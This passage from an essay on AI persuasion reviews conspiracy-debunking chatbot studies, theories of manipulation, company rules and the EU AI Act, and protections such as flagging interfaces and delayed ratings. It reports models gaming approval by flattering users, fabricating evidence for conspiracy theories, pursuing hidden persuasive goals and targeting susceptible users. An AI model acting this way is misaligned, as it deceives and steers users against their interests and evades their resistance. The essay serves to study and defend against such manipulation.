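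Most research on reactance measures whether people agreed with a message. These studies measured whether treatment helped, which is much better evidence that avoiding reactance can benefit the person being persuaded and not just the persuader. However, less reactant patients also did better with more directive therapists, though this effect was smaller. A salesperson could use the same finding to work out which customers to push. Using it is acceptable in therapy because the therapist does so to help patients with the problem they came with.

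### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also change beliefs that people usually defend. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, with instructions to persuade them "very effectively". Participants knew they were talking to an AI. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the effect had not faded after two months.

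In 2026, the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The exact figures may change, but the main finding looks sound.

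Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, report that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method, although nobody had told it to. Some people still resented it, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, found that the chatbot's persuasive effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without giving counterevidence, so a pleasant manner was not enough. The effect held up when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds.

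*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a chatbot about the conspiracy theories reduced belief by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts, and by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot used less evidence than in conversations about older theories. It asked more questions and emphasized how much was still unknown. These techniques are gentle, but they are also appropriate when there is little evidence.

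### What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with manipulation, and low-reactance influence is a hard case for each of the main accounts.

#### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. In a 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues explain that covertness matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. This account correctly treats it as wrong for an assistant to invent a story about a patient who regretted stopping their tablets and tell it as if it had just come to mind.

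But people often recognise manipulation. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 British adults to imagine someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as hand over money, and to rate 40 techniques on seven-point scales. Making someone feel guilty scored 4.49 on a scale where 4 meant manipulation and 7 coercion, but only 3.13 for how hidden the speaker's intentions would be. Being friendly and helpful scored lowest for harm, at 2.11, but highest for hidden intentions, at 5.06, followed by humour.

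These ratings suggest that influence can be manipulative even when its intentions are clear, and that hidden intentions don't always make it manipulative. They don't prove that friendliness is covert manipulation, since people may have found its intentions hard to read because most friendly people aren't after anything.

#### Misdirected reason

Robert Noggle groups theories of manipulation by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. He develops the trickery view, in which a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, for instance about what to believe, want or pay attention to. This covers both a sycophantic assistant that makes a bad plan look good and a salesperson who confuses customers so that they don't question whether a bargain is real.

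Influence that bypasses reason is sometimes acceptable. If a user keeps forgetting to take their tablets, an assistant might suggest leaving the packet next to their toothbrush. The placement works through habit rather than argument, but few people would call the suggestion manipulative.

The idea of trickery avoids this problem but does not easily account for temptation. Suppose an assistant truthfully describes the taste of a good wine to someone who is trying to give up drinking, and that person believes nothing false. Noggle can reply that the description makes them want the wine more than they should by their own standards, which is also a mistake. But then someone has to decide how strong a feeling should be, and there may be no correct amount of fear about strokes for the user with the tablets.

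#### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, as El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. In his view, manipulators want their influence to work and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. This view explains what is wrong with an open guilt trip, and with a chatbot that has to defend whatever policy a campaign assigns it.

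A caring persuader is a problem for Klenk's account. A nurse who badly wants a patient to understand that strokes are a real danger might double the risk figure. The nurse isn't indifferent to the patient's reasons but still misleads the patient. Klenk could answer that a false figure gives the patient no real reason, but then the nurse's fault is dishonesty rather than indifference.

The account is also hard to apply to AI models, because it isn't clear that a model cares about anything. It could be adapted by asking whether training would have rewarded the answer just as much if its reasons had been bad. The flawed experiment on misleading answers would fail this test, because its reward models couldn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. But the test counts too much as manipulation. A model trained purely on approval might give the user with the tablets exactly the advice a good doctor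 would, and the advice would still count as manipulation.

### Judging an AI system

Carroll and colleagues don't choose between these accounts. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might use, and a difficulty with each.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if changing what they think or do would raise its reward. When users rate answers, this is almost always the case. But a system can also manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to do so.
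- **Intent.** This doesn't require consciousness. One test is whether a system changes tactics to keep its influence when circumstances change. The booking model that took up gentler steering after a filter removed its lies looks like an example, except that it changed through retraining.
- **Covertness.** Researchers can ask people whether they noticed the influence, but the question may itself suggest the answer. Even developers don't fully understand how their models behave.
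- **Harm.** It is hard to say what to compare the person with. Their earlier self is a poor baseline, because people also change when they learn something. The better comparison is with how they would have changed without the system, which nobody can observe.

El-Sayed and colleagues, who include Susser and are mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Both definitions concern the likely effect of an answer, so they apply equally whether a model is scheming or has simply learned the behavior in training.

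The researchers admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may give a client good evidence about exercise and shame them about their body in the same session. Judging each technique separately therefore makes more sense than giving the whole conversation a single label.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Honest persuasion can lead to harm, as when someone convinces a parent to cook a nutritious meal and neither knows that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation fails to respect a person's ability to decide even when it benefits them, so an assistant that tricked a user into taking tablets that saved their life would still have wronged them.

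### Four practical questions

None of these definitions settles every case, but together they suggest questions that a user, developer or regulator could ask.

#### Would the influence survive if the person learned how it works?

The conspiracy dialogues pass the test of disclosure because they worked on people who knew the AI was meant to change their minds. The UK political chatbot lost about half its effect when people were told it was meant to persuade them, so part of its influence probably depended on people not knowing its instructions.

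Studies differ on whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it is an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when the researchers labelled the chatbot as an AI and by 13.8 when they passed it off as a person, such as a journalist. People found it less neutral and more threatening to their freedom when it was labelled as an AI, but the difference in perceived threat did not clearly explain the difference in persuasion. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested a wider range of beliefs and found no difference between presenting the chatbot as an AI and presenting it as an expert.

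Influence can fall after disclosure even when no one was manipulated. The chatbot had the same instructions under both of Ballot's labels, so some people may have dismissed good evidence because of where it came from. A technique can also be harmful and still keep its influence. People recognised the companion app's "one more thing" as manipulative, yet it had still kept them in the conversation.

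#### Is the offered choice real?

Telling someone they are free to refuse is honest only if they can refuse without a penalty and know about the alternatives that would matter to them. Several experiments on choice did not meet the second condition, because they offered people only different ways to comply. An assistant makes the same omission if a user asks about not taking their tablets and it asks only whether they would prefer to take them in the morning or the evening.

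#### Would the method work as well for a false claim?

If a method of persuasion would work equally well for true and false claims, its success is no evidence that a claim is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

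| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Without a requirement to be accurate, the method worked about equally well in both directions. People's ratings did not help to tell the two apart. With either of the first two versions, people rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, and the chatbot that made them as less adversarial and no more biased. One would expect this if people judge a conversation partly by whether it challenges them.

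Requiring accuracy cut the harmful effect by roughly two thirds and barely changed the helpful one. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations the chatbot didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. So whether the chatbot informed or misled people depended mostly on the limits on what it could say, and much less on its manner.

Even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. The chatbot could still mislead people by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. An assistant could do the same to the user with the tablets by listing real side effects without saying how rare they are.

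#### Can the person easily say no later?

Influence can last without eroding autonomy. People who gave up a conspiracy theory for two months could presumably have gone back to it if they had found better evidence. Autonomy depends more on whether people still have the information, confidence and practical means to change their minds than on how long the influence lasts.

Beliefs that a chatbot has just created seem fairly easy to undo. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers knew which claims were false and corrected them immediately. Outside an experiment, people have to discover the false claims themselves, which is harder if they rely on the same assistant to check things or if it led them to the belief in steps too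 small to notice.

### The same words, used well and badly

The questions matter most when the wording alone doesn't show whether the assistant is communicating skillfully or eroding the user's autonomy. Each row of the table shows two situations in which the assistant says the same thing to the user with the tablets.

| What the assistant says | Used well | Used badly |
|---|---|---|
| "It's your decision." | It has explained the risks of stopping, and that the doctor could change the dose or the drug. | It has left out the other drugs and quoted only the most frightening figures about strokes. |
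| "It's understandable that you're worried about side effects." | It goes on to explain how common they are and which ones need a doctor. | It is building trust before it recommends a herbal remedy sold by the company that runs it. |
| "What would change your mind?" | It looks for that evidence, and tells the user if it can't find any. | It makes up that evidence. |

In the first pair, the user is free to decide in both cases but knows all their options in only one, so the question about real choice separates the two. It would do so even if the slanted version led to the better outcome, because the user might have preferred a different drug to either continuing or stopping.

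The second pair of cases differs in how users would react if they learned the assistant's purpose. A user who learned about the herbal remedy would probably stop finding the sympathy comforting, but a user who learned that the honest assistant was trying to put them at ease might not mind. Sympathy can be both useful and sincere in purpose. In the conspiracy dialogues about Trump and Kirk, the chatbot told people that their scepticism was understandable before it disagreed with them.

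The third pair differs in truthfulness. Asking what would change someone's mind is good practice in an honest discussion, but a dishonest persuader can use the answer to decide what to fabricate. In one conversation that Costello and colleagues describe, a participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The standard GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, agreed and invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after another conversation corrected the claims.

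A reviewer who saw only the assistant's sentence couldn't tell the good use from the bad one. They would also need to know what the assistant had left out, whose interests it was serving and whether its evidence was real.

### What company rules and EU law prohibit

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, told models not to try to change anyone's mind. If a user believed the Earth was flat, the model was supposed to give the scientific view, then add that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. The February 2025 version instead banned a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so it would rule out the slanted "It's your decision" if the slant came from the model.

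Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, limits the methods Claude may use to change people's minds. It may use evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test resembles the question about disclosure and has the same weakness, which is that some manipulation works even when it is disclosed.

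Such documents describe a company's aims. In early 2026, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations, and 41% of its claims were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, and mostly argued against the theory instead. The two companies' rules on manipulation are too similar for anyone to have predicted this difference by reading them.

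Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

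An assistant that misled the user into stopping their tablets might meet these conditions, since a resulting stroke would clearly be a significant harm. One that misled them into buying a useless but harmless remedy probably wouldn't. Misleading the user in either case would go against both company documents. The law therefore addresses the worst outcomes, while the companies' rules also cover how the assistant persuades.

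The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say the ban can cover manipulation that no human intended, despite the word "purposefully". They mention that a model might learn to manipulate during training by gaming human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, and it would still be difficult to prove that such a model had impaired someone's judgement, let alone caused significant harm.

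### Can people consent to being persuaded?

One answer is that people can decide how they want to be influenced. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people seek persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. The user with the tablets might tell an assistant, on a good day, "Don't let me talk myself out of these." If the assistant then gave firm reminders, it would be carrying out the user's own decision.

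Consent can justify techniques that would otherwise look manipulative. Someone might agree to let an app choose the timing and wording of its reminders without explaining each choice. According to the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful psychological treatment, for example where the patient has given explicit consent.

But consent covers only what a person had in mind when they gave it. Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. Researchers connected with the University of Zurich caused an outcry when they secretly used chatbots to do the arguing. Wardle and colleagues point out that the researchers had no permission and broke the forum's rules. The members had agreed to let other people try to persuade them, not to take part in an experiment with undisclosed chatbots.

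Agreement given afterwards counts for less, because the influence may have produced it. In the thought experiment about Bob, a recommender converts him to conspiracy theories, and he ends up delighted with what it shows him. Consent given in advance can also be flawed if the person doesn't know who benefits. A user who asks an assistant for help with their blood pressure hasn't agreed to be steered towards herbs that its owner sells.

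The hardest cases arise when people change their minds. Suppose the user who asked for firm reminders now wants to stop because the tablets make them dizzy. This could be an excuse they wanted the assistant to resist, or it could be new information that would have changed their original request. The assistant could remind them of what they asked for, ask about the dizziness, and suggest that they call the doctor before they stop. If they still say no, the earlier request doesn't entitle the assistant to mislead them.

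## How could this be tested, and what would protect people?

A direct test would measure how people react to the same model before and after preference training, both when they know its purpose and when they don't. Researchers already have suitable questionnaires and a disclosure that works. The main obstacle is that the test would need at least 2,000 participants.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody has carried out the experiment proposed here. Researchers would start with an open model that can follow instructions but has had no preference training, and train a copy of it on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They would then instruct both models to persuade someone to choose one of two options, using facts from the same list.

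Half the participants would talk to the original chatbot and half to the trained copy. In each group, a random half would first see a card stating which option the chatbot favours and how it tries to persuade people. The rest would see only a label saying that the chatbot is an AI.

The choice should be personal, because people are more likely to mind pressure about their own lives, but it shouldn't put anyone at risk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, offers a template. Participants in its health experiments compared two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could also give up part of their bonus to try the one they preferred, so the researchers observed what people chose as well as what they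 thought.

Participants would rate their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They would then rate perceived freedom threat, anger and counterarguing, and give the conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Finally, the researchers would explain what the chatbot had been trying to do and how, and ask for the thumbs-up or thumbs-down again.

The table shows how the trained copy would likely compare with the original if training had taught it to communicate better, to evade resistance, or to give in. The last possibility matters because small counselling models trained not to be pushy became worse at staying focused on the client's goal.

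| Measure | Better communication | Learned evasion | Giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, anger and counterarguing without disclosure | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Belief change without disclosure | Same or larger | Same or larger | Smaller |
| Share of belief change that survives disclosure | Same or larger | Much smaller | Hard to tell, as there is little to lose |
| Approval straight after the chat | Higher | Higher | Higher |
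| Approval after the debriefing | Stays high | Falls sharply | Falls a little, if at all |

Reactance falls in all three cases, so measuring it alone couldn't tell them apart. The evidence for evasion would be that disclosure reduces the trained copy's persuasive effect more than the original's. Showing only that disclosure weakens the trained copy wouldn't be enough, because disclosure also halved the effect of the UK political chatbot, whose facts were mostly accurate.

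Researchers should compare this loss as a share of each version's effect as well as in points. Suppose the original moves people by 8 points and the trained copy by 16, and disclosure halves both effects. The trained copy then loses 8 points and the original loses 4, even though both depend equally on concealment. To calculate the shares, researchers would need a fifth group that never talks to a persuasive chatbot, because people's ratings can change without any persuasion.

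To write the card, the researchers could read some of the trained copy's conversations beforehand and list the tactics that had become more common. Quoting the instructions wouldn't reveal habits that came from training, because both versions have the same instructions. Everyone in the disclosure groups should see the same list, or a difference between the cards might explain the result.

Training on approval alone may mostly teach the copy to agree with people, as in the worked example of the four answers about blood-pressure tablets. A second copy, rewarded partly for changing people's choices, would be more likely to learn evasion.

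### How many people would it take?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's intent reduced persuasion by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251

people. The 1.96 is the threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of passing it to 80%. That makes about 250 people per group, or 500 in all.

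The test for evasion needs far more people because it measures whether disclosure affects one version more than the other. This effect, called an interaction, is a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two. This doubles the variance, so each group has to be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two. Detecting an interaction of d = 0.25 therefore takes about 2,000 people. The group without a persuasive chatbot would add about 500, and a second trained copy about 1,000.

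Even 2,000 people may be too few. In the UK experiment, d = 0.25 was about 6.8 points, and the chatbot moved people by only about 13 points in total. If disclosure reduced the original version's effect by 6.8 points, an interaction of the same size would mean that it reduced the trained copy's effect by 13.6, more than the UK chatbot's whole effect. An interaction half that size is more plausible unless training makes the copy much more persuasive, and detecting it would take four times as many people, or about 8,000. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could bring the number down to about 4,000, judging by the margin of error in the UK experiment.

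A positive result wouldn't show how much this matters in ordinary life. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects in studies haven't translated into persuasion in the real world.

### Do existing evaluations measure reactance?

Google DeepMind's study doesn't, although it is unusually detailed in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They gave the model, Gemini 3 Pro, a hidden goal, such as getting people to prefer a particular supplement. In one version, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

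In the policy conversations, an automated grader found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. The share of manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to a model's influence, and vice versa.

After the chat, participants answered questions that included whether the model was knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive, helpful and enjoyable. None asked about anger, pressure or counterarguing, which could have helped explain one of the results. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. Reactance could explain this, since appeals to guilt and fear are easy to recognise as pressure. But the model may also have used these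 appeals when people were already resisting. Including the four standard statements about freedom threat would have helped to separate these explanations with almost no extra effort.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Its contest between AI models and elite debaters measured changes in opinion and charitable donations, which can't show how pressured people felt.

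Other evaluations use simulated users instead of people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations, with another AI model as the judge. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the relevant tests, and supporting users' own learning and agency was a common weakness. Such a benchmark can find pushy or flattering replies at little expense, but it can't measure reactance because simulated users don't experience it.

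One test is unlikely to be enough. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's ranking on manipulation in one task didn't carry over to others. Gemini 3 Pro was also much more persuasive about investments than about supplements, though part of that gap may be because the comparison group's cards about supplements were themselves quite persuasive.

### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

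An interface can point out manipulative tactics as they happen. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested one on 488 American adults who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot was a version of Google's Gemini with instructions to secretly steer people towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing their money towards risky decisions.

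About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted them after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label showed how many replies had used such tactics.

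On a 100-point scale, people with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The true reduction may be larger, because participants discussed a statement they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise anyway.

DISARM also made people trust the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 out of 7, against 5.02) and see its advice as more biased. It had a smaller effect on whether they planned to act on the advice. Even when they could see the tags, people went along without resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They argued with the content in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%.

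Smith and colleagues didn't measure anger or freedom threat, but hostile replies made up only 0.7% of messages. Most people who resisted seem to have stayed calm, as in the political experiments with warnings.

The study also carried out the last step of the proposed experiment by having participants rate the advice again after they learned the chatbot's real aim. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people who had used the ordinary window, who had not known about the manipulation until then.

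The biggest obstacle to using DISARM is that its tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the team tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than it would have by chance. The 78% is therefore what accurate flags can achieve, and nobody yet knows how to produce such flags for an ordinary assistant.

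### Letting people play the model

One possible protection that doesn't rely on detection is literacy training. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model going through training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose between two answers according to a reward model, while a score shows how well they are learning. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade.

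The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play LLMimic or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one recommended hotels while favouring some of them. Playing LLMimic cut the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of people would otherwise have agreed, playing LLMimic would lower the share to about 37%.

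The upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect, so the result needs repeating. People also knew they wouldn't really pay, though the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

It isn't clear why the game worked. It raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the effect either. Players also found the hotel chatbot more persuasive and more truthful than non-players did, so the game didn't simply make them dislike the chatbot. They may have become better at noticing persuasion without resenting it, but Fan and colleagues didn't measure reactance.

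Their results are also a reason to test persuasion on people. The chatbot that asked for money came from an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to get another to pay it. AIs succeed up to 57% of the time in that test, but the chatbot succeeded only 32.4% of the time with people who had watched the video.

### Changing what training rewards

Warnings and games rely on users to resist persuasion. Developers could instead change the training signal so that it rewards a model less for evading that resistance.

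#### Collecting ratings later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise simulated shoppers, who had to rely on the assistant to learn what each product could do. Some models learned from ratings the shoppers gave right after the conversation, and others from ratings they gave after finding out how their purchase had turned out.

When models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while shoppers got worse results. One model learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. Both satisfaction and results improved when models were trained on later ratings.

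The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people.

| Ratings used in training | Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two models apart at first, and the proposed experiment would test for this pattern. A developer who saw only the first column would have no reason to prefer the honest model.

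Developers can simulate outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. Liang and colleagues did this with another AI model, whose forecasts didn't depend on what the assistant had told the shopper. The assistant therefore couldn't raise its score by making the shopper too optimistic, even if some forecasts were wrong.

However, a television's resolution is much easier to check than whether a pill prevented a stroke. Later ratings also don't help if the influence has changed what the person wants, as with the man who comes to love conspiracy theories. Someone steered towards a product that works may never find out that they were steered. In that case, raters would need to learn the assistant's aim as well as the outcome, which this experiment didn't test.

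Asking people for feedback later could also help with companion apps. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes AISI research that followed people over time and found that they sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Counting return visits would reward an app that had this effect, but asking people later whether it had been good for them might not.

#### Leaving resistance out of the reward

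Developers could also stop penalising a model when users argue, say no or sound annoyed, so that training gives it less reward for preventing objections by hiding its influence. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

It would be hard to do completely, because an annoyed user may also give a thumbs-down. It could also backfire, since objections often mean that the assistant is wrong or overbearing. As a compromise, the assistant could act on objections during the conversation, and developers could track them after training without rewarding the model for reducing them.

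Smith and colleagues argue that when a user objects or asks for balance, the model should drop its hidden aim or present other views. Easing off isn't enough, because their manipulative chatbot had instructions to back off when people resisted and still moved people with the ordinary window by 15 points. A useful test would therefore check whether the model returns to its aim a few messages later.

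#### Looking beyond the average

In simulations, models learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies. An average can hide this kind of targeting. If 2% of people shifted by 50 points and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only one point, and a group of 500 would include only about ten of the people affected. Evaluators would have to deliberately recruit people likely to be affected, such as those who depend heavily on AI or rarely question advice. They would also need to limit the harm the test could do to these participants.

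Differences between countries raise the same problem. In the Google DeepMind experiments on health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than others to act on what they had read, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A test that measured only beliefs, or included only British and American users, would have missed this.

### What the protections cost

Both DISARM and LLMimic could make people suspicious of good advice. LLMimic players were less likely to give to a chatbot that had no good reason to ask, but they were also less likely to give to a real charity. Every chatbot in the DISARM experiment was manipulative, so nobody knows how people would have treated an honest one that was wrongly flagged a few times. General trust in AI fell whether or not people had used DISARM, probably because they had all just learned that a chatbot had tried to manipulate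 them. Future tests should include an honest assistant, and count a protection as successful only if it reduces the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice.

People also get used to warnings. In interviews before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues learned that people rarely used a panel with a running list of every tactic, and some found it overwhelming, so the final version interrupts people only once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their disclosure might also become less effective as people see it more often. Neither team followed people beyond a single session.

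Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people can feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. They also worry that a warning could make a manipulative chatbot seem safe to keep using, when it might be best to stop.

A dishonest company could write a false intent disclosure, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. But even an honest company might not know about an aim its model picked up in training.

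Users may also prefer the smoother assistant. In the shopping experiment, the honest model got almost the same immediate ratings as the misleading one. Users may respond differently to advice about their own behaviour, since people were keener to return to a chatbot that took their side in a dispute. The user who wants to stop taking their tablets might leave an assistant that warns them for one that agrees, and never give the later rating that would have favoured the warning.
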